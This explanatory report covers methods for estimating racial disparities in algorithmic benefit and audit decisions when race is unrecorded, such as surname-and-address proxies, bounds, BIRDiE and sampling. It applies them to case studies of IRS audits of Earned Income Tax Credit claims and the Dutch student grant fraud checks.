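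When the outcome depends only on the group, the weighted estimator recovers a share of the true disparity equal to Var(p) ÷ [P(1 − P)], where p is each person's probability of belonging to group A and P is that group's overall share. For the first set of surnames, this is 0.06 ÷ 0.21, or 29 percent. Surnames identify Hispanic Americans much better than Black Americans, so an audit within one neighbourhood will probably understate a gap affecting Black applicants more than an equal gap affecting Hispanic applicants.

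### When the error changes direction

Aid differs from lending in another way. Living in a poor area lowers the chance of getting a loan, but it can raise the chance of getting aid. To see what this does, keep the approval rates of the poor area and add a rich one where the programme approves fewer people:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich area (70 A, 30 B) | 60% | 40% | 54% |
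| Poor area (30 A, 70 B) | 90% | 70% | 76% |
| **Both** | **69%** | **61%** | **65%** |

Group B's approval rate is 20 points lower than group A's in each area and 8 points lower overall. Using only addresses and a cut-off of 0.5, the thresholded estimator gives approval rates of 54 percent for group A and 76 percent for group B, a 22-point advantage for group B. The weighted estimator gives group B an advantage of about 9 points. An agency that relied on either estimate would conclude that it favours group B, although it refuses group B more often.

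Chen and colleagues cover this case by proving that the thresholded estimate is too low when group A does better than its group B neighbours and members of both groups do better in areas where group B predominates. Hospital aid granted by a score that includes the ZIP code could easily meet both conditions. When an algorithm chooses whom to check, living in a poor area may instead make the bad outcome more likely, as in lending. Auditors therefore can't assume that the error will have the same direction in benefits decisions as in mortgage lending.

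### Adding the algorithm's own inputs

One remedy relies on the decision coming from an algorithm. Both Chen and colleagues and McCartan and colleagues note that the weighted estimator is correct if the race probabilities account for every input the algorithm uses. People with identical inputs get identical decisions, whatever their race, so the covariance in the formula is then zero.

Suppose the algorithm in the poor area approves everyone who has supplied a bank statement, which 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B have done. Group A makes up 270 (35.5 percent) of the 760 people with a statement and 30 (12.5 percent) of the 240 without one. If the auditor uses these two probabilities instead of 0.3 for everyone, the weighted estimator gives the correct approval rates of 90 and 70 percent.

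The probabilities are hard to find. Census tables don't break down race by possession of a bank statement, and Kenya's means test has 43 inputs. The argument also covers only the algorithm's output. If an employee makes the final decision, as in Britain's Universal Credit advances, the employee may respond to something that isn't in the data.

### Bounds

Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor with two datasets. One contains decisions, surnames and addresses, and the other, such as the census, contains race, surnames and addresses. The auditor can't link a person's race to the decision about them. Kallus and colleagues prove that more than one disparity fits both datasets unless surname and address perfectly predict either race or the decision. They therefore bound the disparity by calculating the lowest and highest values consistent with the data.

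In the poor area, 760 of 1,000 applicants got aid and 300 belong to group A. If all 300 members of group A were approved, the other 460 approvals went to the 700 members of group B, for a rate of 66 percent and a disparity of 34 points. If all 240 refused applicants belong to group A, the algorithm approved only 60 of its members, or 20 percent, and everyone in group B, for a disparity of −80 points. In general, the number of approved people in group A is at least the larger of zero and (approved + group A − total applicants), and at most the smaller of approved and group A. An auditor calculates these limits for each combination of surname and address, then adds them up.

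The next table applies this to the same 1,000 people, whose true disparity is 20 points:

| Information used | Weighted estimate | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Address only | 0 | −80 to +34 |
| Address and weakly informative surnames | 5.7 | −29 to +34 |
| Address and distinctive surnames | 14.7 | +3 to +31 |

When surnames are distinctive, the bounds show that group A does better, without any assumption about how surname or race relates to the decision. The bounds in the other two rows include zero. An agency would make a serious mistake if it reported such a result as showing no disparity, because the result is equally consistent with a gap of 34 points.

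Real proxies tend to give wide bounds. Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies because the file had no surnames. Every range comparing one race with the rest contained the true disparity, but every range also included zero. They could narrow the range obtained using income by assuming that the racial mix of approved and of refused applicants changes only gradually as income rises. With this assumption, white applicants' approval rate was either higher than Black applicants' or about the same. A benefit with a strict income limit could break the assumption, because almost everyone just below the limit gets the benefit, while just above it only a few exceptions do.

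Even the basic bounds assume that the census gives the right racial mix for the people in the programme, but applicants often differ from their neighbours. Suppose the census puts group A at 30 percent of the area, but half the applicants belong to it. The algorithm could then approve all of group A and 52 percent of group B and still have an overall rate of 76 percent. The true disparity would be 48 points, well outside the bounds.

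### Bounds on wrongful decisions

An auditor may care more about error rates, such as the share of honest claimants whom a fraud model flags, than about approval rates. Kallus and colleagues also derive bounds for racial gaps in these rates. Such gaps are usually harder to bound tightly because the racial mix of the honest claimants is unknown too.

Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, 300 from group A and 700 from group B. Of these, 900 are honest, and the model wrongly flags 90 of them. In the worst case for group A, all 90 belong to it, and so do all 100 dishonest claimants. The model has then flagged 45 percent of group A's 200 honest members and none of group B's. In the worst case for group B, it has flagged 15 percent of that group's 600 honest members and none of group A's. If the auditor knew that honest claimants had the same racial mix as all claimants, the two extremes would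 shrink to 33 and 14 percent.

These bounds can be informative when the proxies are very good. Kallus and colleagues applied them to an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using records of 4,891 patients. As proxies, they used genetic variants that are closely related to both race and the right dose. The bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. The bounds did not show whether it treated Black patients worse than white patients.

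Doctors had worked out the right dose for every patient in that study. Benefit agencies learn the correct answer only for the people they chose to approve or investigate, a problem known as selective labels. An agency that has never looked into the unflagged claims doesn't know how many of them were honest, so it can't calculate the bounds without assuming a number. The recorded answers can also be wrong, as they were when Michigan's unemployment system treated data discrepancies as fraud. Carefully investigating a random sample of claims would help with both problems.

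### Using the surname as an instrument

A stronger assumption gives a single estimate instead of a range. In the poor area, the algorithm approved 82 percent of the people with the first kind of surname and 72 percent of those with the second. Assume that surnames make no difference among people of the same race in the same area. The two approval rates can then differ only because the racial mix differs. If a and b are the approval rates of the two groups, then:

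0.6a + 0.4b = 82

0.1a + 0.9b = 72

The solution is a = 90 and b = 70, the true rates. Statisticians call the surname an instrument here, a variable that is related to the missing one (race) but has no other connection to the outcome.

McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), does this with thousands of surnames at once. It also keeps every estimated rate between 0 and 100 percent, while simple equations fitted to noisy data may give rates outside that range. In one version, estimates for areas with few people draw partly on results from other areas. On the North Carolina voter data, BIRDiE estimated the Black-white gap in Democratic registration at 48 to 49 points, against the true 54.6. Assigning each voter to the most probable race gave 32.5 points. Across the study's comparisons, BIRDiE cut the error by up to 84 percent.

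The researchers then applied BIRDiE to 17 million US tax returns and estimated that 10.6 percent of white filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5 percent of Black filers and 4.6 percent of Hispanic filers. BIRDiE can also compare people at the same level of another variable, so an aid auditor could use it to estimate approval rates by race within an income band. The auditor would have to assume that, among people of the same race and area, surnames are unrelated to both income and approval.

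Four things could break the method in an aid programme.

Estimating a disparity from surnames and addresses requires each area to have at least as many distinct surname patterns as racial groups. With two groups and only an address, there is one equation and two unknowns. When two groups have similar surnames, as many Black and white Americans do, the equations are nearly the same, so small random differences produce large errors.

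Some agencies match applicants to bank, property or wage records. If the matching often fails for people with double or hyphenated surnames, surnames directly affect the eligibility decision.

Racial categories can be too broad to give accurate estimates. Within the "Asian" category, for example, surnames are partly related to country of origin, which may be related to income or immigration status and so to eligibility. McCartan and colleagues tested for this by adding nine surname groups, sorted by origin, to their model. The estimated rates of party registration changed by 1 point on average and by 3.6 at most. These small changes are reassuring for estimates of party registration, but benefit rules often treat recent immigrants differently, so an aid auditor should repeat the test.

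Many women have a husband's surname, which is evidence of his race and only indirectly of theirs. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, studied 38 million voters in six Southern states and found that about 13 percent of Asian women shared the surname of a partner of another race. These women differed politically from other Asian women, which violates BIRDiE's assumption. Methods such as BIRDiE nearly doubled the estimated gap in party support between Asian men and women.

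The problem could be worse for aid, because a spouse's income often counts towards eligibility. Dasanaike gives a formula for the resulting error in the weighted estimator:

m(1 − m)(p₀ − p₁) ÷ [m p₁ + (1 − m) p₀] × d

Here m is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race, p₁ is their average probability of belonging to their own group, p₀ is the same probability for the group's other women, and d is the difference in outcome between the two sets of women. If m is 0.13, p₀ is 0.6, p₁ is 0.1 and the two sets' approval rates differ by 10 points, the error in the women's approval rate is about 1 point, which is small relative to a racial gap of 20 points but large relative to a gap of 2.

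Previous surnames help where an agency has them. Dasanaike looked at Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared their new surname. Using the current surname correctly classified 10.9 percent of them, while using the earlier surname correctly classified 50.6 percent. If the file has no previous surnames, the auditor can ignore the surnames of women who share one with their partner and rely on first name and address, though this is somewhat less accurate.

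Fisher and colleagues, who work for the software company Stratyfy, offer a simpler version of the instrument approach. It fits one regression to everyone instead of solving for each area, but it also assumes that address has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race. Aid programmes are likely to violate this assumption. In the example with a rich and a poor area, a regression on the address probabilities would put group B 55 points ahead, when it is really 8 points behind.

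One remedy is to drop the address and estimate race from the surname alone, although this makes the results noisier. Another is to replace the general population's racial mix, as the starting point for the estimate, with one that fits the applicants' incomes. In a test with Los Angeles mortgage data, these two changes combined with the regression cut the typical error in the Black-white adverse impact ratio from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

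All these versions require data on which surnames go with which groups. Where no table of names by group exists, Chasalow and colleagues propose combining BIRDiE with their name-list method.

### Asking a sample of applicants

The remaining option is to ask some of the applicants their race. If a random 200 people in the poor area all answered, about 60 would belong to group A and 140 to group B, and the estimated disparity would be 20 points with a margin of error of about 11 points. With a sample of 1,000 from a similar population, the margin would be about 5 points. This method needs no surnames, census data or assumptions about how race relates to the outcome, and even the sample of 200 does better than the weighted estimate based on address.

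A sample can also improve the proxy. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues estimate the racial mix separately for each outcome, so approved and refused applicants from the same area no longer get the same probabilities. They add a fraction η of each group's census count to its count in the sample. Suppose the census counts 3,000 people from group A and 7,000 from group B in the area, and the sample includes 48 refused applicants, of whom 6 belong to group A. With η = 1, the census counts dominate, and the estimated share of group A among refused applicants is 30 percent. With η = 0.001, it is (3 + 6) ÷ (10 + 48), or 16 percent, much closer to the actual 12.5 percent in the sample. The researchers chose the value of η that gave the smallest error on their training data, and small values worked best.

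The sample helps less when the outcome is rare. If an agency checks 3 percent of claims, a random sample of 1,000 claimants will include only about 30 whose claims were checked, too few to divide by race and area. The auditor would need to sample checked claimants at a higher rate and correct for that in the analysis.

Non-response is a bigger problem. People whom an agency has just refused, or is investigating for fraud, have good reason not to tell it their race. If refused applicants respond less often, an auditor who knows how many people the agency refused can correct for this by weighting the answers to match. But if refused members of group B are less willing to answer than refused members of group A, the survey will understate group B's share of the refusals, and neither a larger sample nor weighting by outcome will fix it. An agency could reduce this risk by asking everyone when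 they apply, before they know the result, and keeping the answers away from the people and models that make the decision.

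## What did these methods show about tax audits of people claiming credits?

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough use of these methods on a public benefit. It estimated how much more often the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers than everyone else. Outsiders can rarely study this question because tax returns are private and the IRS keeps its selection rules confidential. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023), that changed when President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affect racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team on anonymised returns.

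### The credit and the audits

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax someone owes, the government pays them the difference. It is the largest cash safety-net programme in the United States, reaching about 31 million households at a cost of $64 billion a year. The amount depends heavily on how many children a worker has. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more. A child normally counts only if he or she is under 19 (or under 24 and a full-time student), is related to the claimant, and has lived with the claimant for more than half the year.

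Those family rules are hard to check from a tax return, so the IRS relies on other records. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes the main system, the Dependent Database. It compares returns with a federal register of child support and custody orders and with a Social Security file that links newborns to their parents. If a return conflicts with these records or breaks another rule, a model gives it a risk score. The IRS then audits returns from the highest score downwards until it has filled its planned workload. In 2014, this system selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited, and no employee reviewed the selections.

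An audit can hurt a claimant even if the claim is correct. The IRS conducted 94 percent of these audits by mail in 2014, and it started two-thirds of them before paying the refund. It freezes the credit until the audit ends, and the claimant has to send documents proving, for example, that a child lived with her. If she doesn't reply, she normally loses the credit. Between 25 and 36 percent of audits from the Dependent Database ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022. Some of the claimants who didn't reply were probably eligible, as IRS officials acknowledged to GAO.

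### Two estimates that can enclose the true gap

Elzayn and colleagues used BIFSG to estimate the probability b that each taxpayer was Black. They calculated the gap in audit rates with both the weighted estimator and a linear estimator. The linear estimator fits a straight line to audit rates against b, and the line's slope is the predicted difference in audit rate between a taxpayer with b = 1 and one with b = 0.

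Let Y be 1 for a taxpayer whom the IRS audits and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else. The true gap is the audit rate of Black taxpayers minus that of others. If the probabilities are accurate and the sample is large:

weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

linear estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

The covariance in the weighted formula is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The covariance in the linear formula is positive if, among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the linear estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them.

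Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both associations to be positive. Black Americans marry at lower rates than other groups, and unmarried claimants are more likely to have trouble meeting the rules on claiming children. Names and addresses capture this difference only in part, so Black taxpayers should still face more audits than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black. Among people of the same race, a higher probability should go with a higher audit rate, because some research finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names are poorer on average, and poorer people face more audits over part of the income range.

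Here is an invented example with 2,000 taxpayers, half of whom have a probability of 0.2 and half a probability of 0.8:

| Audit rate | Black | Not Black | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.2 (200 Black, 800 not) | 3% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Probability 0.8 (800 Black, 200 not) | 4% | 2% | 3.6% |
| **Both** | **3.8%** | **1.2%** | **2.5%** |

The true gap in audit rates is 2.6 percentage points. The weighted estimator gives rates of 3.16 and 1.84 percent, a gap of 1.3 points. The linear estimator gives a gap of 3.7 points, because the overall audit rate rises by 2.2 points as the probability rises by 0.6, and 2.2 ÷ 0.6 is about 3.7. The true gap lies between the two estimates because both conditions hold. The audit rate is higher for Black taxpayers in each row and higher for people with a probability of 0.8 in each column.

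In an aid programme, the two covariances can easily have opposite signs. They did in the earlier example, where the programme approved more people in a poor area than in a rich one. Both estimators showed group B ahead when it was behind, so an auditor who treated the two results as bounds would get even the direction of the disparity wrong.

An auditor can't detect this from the estimates alone. The weighted estimate always equals the linear estimate multiplied by Var(b) ÷ [mean of b × (1 − mean of b)], a number between 0 and 1 that is 0.36 in the tax example. The two estimates therefore always have the same sign, and the range between them never includes zero unless both are zero. So a range that excludes zero means little here until someone has checked the signs of the covariances, even though excluding zero is usually reassuring.

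### Checking the signs in North Carolina

The main data covered about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, the most recent year for which nearly all audits were complete. The IRS had audited 780,627 of them, or 0.53 percent. The researchers had a usable first name, surname and address for 73 percent of the returns, and at least two of the three for 97 percent.

Checking the signs of the two covariances required taxpayers whose race was known, so Treasury economists matched North Carolina's voter file to about 2.5 million tax records, covering 47 percent of the state's taxpayers. Both covariances were positive among all matched taxpayers and among EITC claimants, by margins too large to attribute to chance. Among people who did not claim the credit, the same-race covariance was close to zero, so the linear estimate is not a reliable upper bound for them.

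The match also gave the actual gap in audit rates among these voters. The table compares it, after weighting the voters to resemble taxpayers nationally, with the national estimates:

| | Weighted: Black / others | Linear: Black / others | Estimated gap | Actual gap, matched voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 1.24% / 0.43% | 1.71% / 0.36% | 0.81 to 1.34 points | 1.28 points |
| EITC claimants | 2.99% / 1.04% | 3.73% / 0.85% | 1.95 to 2.89 points | 2.39 points |
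| Everyone else | 0.40% / 0.30% | 0.47% / 0.29% | 0.10 to 0.18 points | 0.27 points |

The actual gap falls inside the range for all taxpayers and for claimants. It lies above the range for non-claimants, which the covariance test had indicated was possible.

Overall, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Among people claiming the credit, it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others.

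Elzayn and colleagues also applied the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, which do not need the assumption about signs, and could not rule out that the IRS audited Black taxpayers less often than others. In the study's figures, of every 10,000 taxpayers to whom BIFSG gave a probability of 95 percent or more of being Black, about 9,820 are Black and 180 are not, and the IRS audited 199. The data do not rule out that those 199 included all 180 people who are not Black. That would be an absurd pattern of tax enforcement, but the bounds have to allow for it, so they reveal little about rare outcomes even with an excellent proxy.

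### Where the gap was

The racial gap in audit rates was largest among people who claimed the credit. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people, but neither fact would produce a gap among the claimants themselves.

How much of the total gap arose among claimants is harder to determine, because the answer depends on how much weight the calculation gives to the gap among claimants. The researchers' preferred calculation attributes 70 to 73 percent of the total to that gap and another 20 to 21 percent to different rates of claiming. The first figure can be as high as 83 percent if the weight is the share of Black taxpayers who claim, which is about twice the share of others, and as low as 32 percent if it is the share of other taxpayers who claim. GAO quotes 78 percent from an earlier version of the study, which is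 one reasonable answer among several.

Nearly all of the gap came from audits by post. Black and other taxpayers faced in-person audits at about the same rate. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed the credit with dependants. In this group, the audit rate for Black men was more than 4 percentage points higher than for other men.

### Why the system picked Black claimants more often

The selection system used neither race nor location as an input, so the researchers ruled out disparate treatment for EITC claims, at least in the sense of treating identical returns differently. They then asked whether Black claimants simply underreported more tax. They couldn't use ordinary audits to find out because of the selective labels problem. Instead, they used 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014 that the IRS had chosen at random and examined almost line by line for research.

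These methods showed that Black claimants tended to underreport more than other claimants. But the IRS also audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts, and this was true at every level of underreporting. The way the system ranked returns must therefore have added to the gap in audit rates.

The researchers then simulated other ways of picking returns. They took the claimants in the random sample, ranked them by different criteria and "audited" the top 1.45 percent, which was the real audit rate for claimants. Two of the rankings used the errors that the random audits had actually found, as if the IRS could know them in advance. The other two used predictions from a random forest, a machine-learning model that averages many decision trees, trained on much the same information as the IRS has. All the rates by race are weighted estimates:

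| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Errors found per year | Staff cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
| Actual overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |

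The rates in the last row are very close to the real audit rates of 2.99 and 1.04 percent. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The real audits also tracked predicted overclaims much more closely than predicted total underreporting. This evidence is indirect because the actual rules are secret, but it is consistent. A large part of the gap came from a policy choice to look for overclaimed credits instead of unpaid tax of every kind.

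That choice matters because the two kinds of error occur on different returns. The people who owe the most have substantial business income and hide so much of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. They are disproportionately not Black. Of the returns with the most underreported tax, 86 percent understated business income and 27 percent wrongly claimed a dependant. For the returns with the most overclaimed credits, the figures were 27 percent and 80 percent respectively.

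Random audits found errors in claiming dependants on an estimated 27 to 31 percent of Black claimants' returns, compared with 15 to 16 percent of other claimants'. The rules probably contribute to this difference. For example, a man who helps to support his partner's child can't claim that child if the couple are unmarried, however long they have lived together, and a smaller share of Black couples are married.

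The choice of target explains part of the gap, but errors in prediction also seem to add to it. If the IRS had known exactly who was overclaiming credits, the gap would have been 1.08 points, compared with 1.75 points when the model had to predict it and 1.96 points in reality. Incomplete birth records are a likely cause of the errors. The father was missing from the records of 54 percent of the children claimed by Black taxpayers, but only 37 percent of those claimed by others. If a father with a valid claim is missing from the records, the IRS can't use them to confirm his relationship to the child, which would help explain the wide gap among unmarried men. When the researchers removed six inputs that were unevenly distributed by race, their model found about as much overclaiming with a much smaller gap. They caution that the same change might not work in the IRS's own system.

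### Would changing the target be worth the cost?

Cost is the best practical argument for the existing approach. A typical postal audit of an EITC return cost $23 in staff time, while auditing a return with substantial business income cost $370. Ranking by predicted total underreporting instead of predicted overclaims would raise the share of audits that go to business returns from 3 to 93 percent and the annual cost from $13 million to $134 million. Staff who check birth certificates can't immediately switch to examining business accounts, so in the short run the IRS would probably have to do fewer audits.

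Still, spending the extra $121 million would uncover another $1.8 billion in errors. A much higher estimate of staff time, taken from the intensive research audits, would raise the extra cost to about $295 million. The $1.8 billion is the amount auditors would recommend, before appeals and unpaid debts, so the Treasury would collect less. But it would need to collect only a small share of that amount to cover the extra cost.

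Another reason IRS officials gave GAO was that claims for the credit have a high rate of improper payments, which the government should not have made or made in the wrong amount, and federal law requires the agency to plan how to reduce them. Elzayn and colleagues reply that Congress has not told the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other errors. They have the better argument on revenue alone, since a dollar of credit wrongly paid costs the Treasury as much as a dollar of unpaid tax.

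However, changing the target would not equalize audit rates. If the IRS selected returns by predicted total underreporting, it would audit other claimants nearly four times as often as Black claimants. The study recommends moving towards that target "at least in part", and a mixture of the two targets could produce a gap in between. The researchers also tested keeping the share of business returns as it was and changing only the ranking within each type of return. Black claimants then made up more of the people selected than under the unrestricted ranking, but the gap was still smaller than in actual audits.

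### How far the findings reach

The 2014 returns are now more than a decade old. The researchers found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, so 2014 was not unusual. But the IRS replaced its scoring model in 2024, and the old figures can't show how the new model behaves.

The North Carolina check covers registered voters whose name and address matched a tax return. People who move often or can't vote are less likely to be included, and weighting by observable characteristics may not fully correct for that. Repeating the check in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee gave similar results, although with fewer matches, because those voter files dated from 2023. All seven states are in the South, but there is some support from elsewhere. In a working paper cited by Elzayn and colleagues, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson found the same kind of gap in a national sample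 of people living in certain tax-subsidised apartments.

BIFSG also seemed to underestimate how many EITC claimants were Black, as one would expect when applicants differ from their neighbours. Correcting the probabilities with the North Carolina data widened the range for claimants to about 1.8 to 3.5 points. Using addresses alone gave a similar range of 1.6 to 3.5 points. The finding that the IRS audited Black claimants far more often holds under all these changes, but the exact ratio is less certain than "2.9 to 4.4" suggests.

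The signs of the covariances must be checked again for each subgroup. Among married couples filing jointly for the credit, one covariance had the wrong sign, so the linear estimate may not be an upper limit for them. The same applies to taxpayers with high incomes. An aid auditor comparing people within income bands would need a sample with known race that is large enough to test the signs in each band.

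The study compares Black taxpayers with everyone else, including Hispanic people of any race and people who report more than one race. If the IRS also audited Hispanic taxpayers more often than white ones, the gap between Black and white taxpayers would be larger than the gap the study reports. The study also uses one probability of race per return, so it treats a married couple as having the race of the person listed first.

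The IRS showed members of the research team how it selects returns for audit, but they could not publish which characteristics drive the selection. Readers can follow how the simulated models produce a gap, but they have to trust the researchers' account of parts of the real system.

### What the IRS did next

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. In May the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, acknowledged racial disparities in how the agency selected EITC returns, and in September he told members of Congress that the IRS would change its methods and reduce postal audits of certain credits. Meanwhile, the agency's researchers had confirmed the gap and named incomplete data on children's families and outdated models as possible causes.

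GAO reported in April 2024 that the IRS had no systematic way of checking the Dependent Database for bias. Some of the database's risk scores varied by sex, and nobody had updated them since 2001. In the scoring model that the IRS was then replacing, a return could break every rule that another return broke, plus several more, and still get a lower risk score. An IRS assessment in 2011 had found the custody register too unreliable to justify denying credits without an audit, but the agency continued to use it to choose whose refunds to freeze for an audit.

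GAO's most important criticism was of how the IRS measures the success of its audits. The IRS aims for a low "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the tax return unchanged. When a claimant never replies, the IRS refuses the credit and counts the audit as a change. It also uses past results to plan future audits, so it could end up selecting the kinds of people who don't answer letters over the kinds who make false claims. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply.

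IRS officials responded that this overstates errors to a similar degree for Black and other taxpayers, and that earlier research had not suggested that large numbers of people who failed to reply were eligible. Even if both points are right, Black claimants would still lose more valid credits in proportion to their numbers, because they are audited more often. GAO made six recommendations, including excluding unanswered audits from the no-change rate, and the IRS accepted them all. GAO lists all six as open, with progress updates from January 2025.

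*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters (TIGTA), found that the division handling most of these cases started 86,521 EITC audits in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53 percent from 183,607. But the division started almost as many audits in total as before, because it increased its other audits from 64,526 to 160,107. Nearly all of its planned audits involve people with incomes below $400,000. Whether the overall racial gap narrowed therefore depends partly on whom these other audits affected.

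Fewer audits can also shrink a gap without making selection fairer. If the IRS had cut its 2014 EITC audits by 53 percent and picked people in the same way, the weighted estimates of the audit rate would have fallen from 2.99 to 1.41 percent for Black claimants and from 1.04 to 0.49 percent for others. The gap would have dropped from 1.95 points to 0.92, but Black claimants would still have been audited at 2.9 times the rate of others. Fewer families would have had their refunds frozen, which is a benefit, but a test of the selection system has to include the ratio as well as the gap.

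The IRS also began to change how it selects returns to audit. It introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two trials of machine learning. One would replace the existing rules for checking whether people qualify for credits. The other began in August 2024 and picks returns with doubtful business expenses. This tests the study's main recommendation, although only through audits by post. Working with the Social Security Administration, the IRS filled in many of the parents' missing Social Security numbers, but Black and Hispanic fathers' numbers were still missing more often than white fathers' numbers.

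The IRS now uses BIFSG to estimate the racial make-up of the people it has audited. It told GAO that it does not and will not use such predictions to choose whom to audit. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the gap and planned to wait until most audits had closed before analysing them. Waiting makes sense for judging how accurate the audits were, but the IRS could measure who was selected as soon as it opened the audits. The agency agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

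The IRS is still under pressure to audit these claims. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. A month later, *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest people. If the IRS responds to the higher error rate by auditing more credit claims by mail, the racial gap could widen again unless the new models select people differently from the old one.

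## What can an auditor do where names and addresses are not enough?

The researchers who studied US tax audits could estimate race using census data on the racial mix of surnames, then check their estimates against voter files that record race. Most countries have neither source. Even with such data, an auditor can't tell from a surname whether someone is disabled, and surnames are a poor guide to whether people can read an official letter or where their parents were born. For example, many Dutch families with roots in Suriname, a former colony, have Dutch surnames.

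An auditor can look for someone else who records the attribute, ask people for it directly, or run a test that doesn't need the attribute. Investigators tried several of these approaches on the same Dutch system for checking student grants, so the results can be compared.

### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents get about €2,200 a year more than those who live at home, according to Erasmus Magazine's *10,000 students to receive compensation after discriminatory fraud checks*. Some claim the higher grant while still living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency, DUO, used a score to help decide whose address to check:

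score = education factor × (points for age and distance from parents + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest level of vocational education, 1.1 for higher vocational levels, 1.0 for professional colleges and 0.8 for universities. Younger students and those living closer to their parents got more points. The adjustment added as many as 30 points for some students aged 21 and over. A 21-year-old living 5 to 10 kilometres from her parents got 55 points. Without an adjustment, multiplying by the education factor gave her a score of 66 at the lowest vocational level and 44 at university. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk, so she was high risk at the lowest vocational level but not at university.

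Employees went through the students in order of score and chose whom to investigate. Contractors then visited the address. If DUO concluded that the student didn't live there, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

The education minister told the lower house of parliament that DUO stopped using the score in June 2023, as soon as journalists reported that it mainly checked students from ethnic minorities. The ministry then hired the consultancy PwC, which had no data on individual students' origins and used migration statistics for their postcodes instead. PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked students in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more often than the score would justify. The minister acknowledged indirect discrimination on that evidence and apologised in March 2024.

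### Linkage through a statistics office

Two months later, Statistics Netherlands supplied much better evidence. DUO gave its records to the office, which counted students by their own and their parents' country of birth for each risk category, each outcome of the checks, and many combinations of education, age and distance. The figures covered 1,401 groups of students over five years. The office rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld very small groups so that DUO and its auditors could not learn any one student's origin.

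Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias, followed the students through the process. A student has a non-European background here if the student or a parent was born outside Europe. These are the figures for 2014:

| Stage | Students | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Had a high-risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
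| Had a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no breach | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| DUO found a breach | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch descent to have a high-risk score, but 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a visit. They were also 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

Most of the gap therefore arose after the algorithm had assigned the risk categories. Employees picked about 5.6 percent of high-risk students and 0.4 percent of the rest. If they had applied those rates regardless of origin, students with a non-European background would have been about 1.7 times as likely to get a visit, instead of 6.2 times. The order of the list can't easily explain the difference. Even in the highest risk category, 43.5 percent of students had a non-European background, compared with 73.9 percent of the high-risk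 students whom employees picked.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual employees were prejudiced, but it did not investigate the cause. One possibility is the work instructions, which told employees to skip student houses and to consider whether a student was registered with relatives.

An audit of the score alone could have been misleading in 2019. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch descent to have a high-risk score. Many of them had parents whose address DUO didn't know, which set the score to zero. Employees still picked students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch descent.

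The 2014 table also implies that DUO found a breach in about 60 percent of its visits to students with a non-European background, and in about 17 percent of its visits to everyone else. This is the best argument in DUO's defence, but it doesn't show that students with a non-European background broke the rules more often, because employees had not chosen either group at random and nobody could test whether the visits themselves were fair. DUO had also checked some students at random, but too few to compare by origin.

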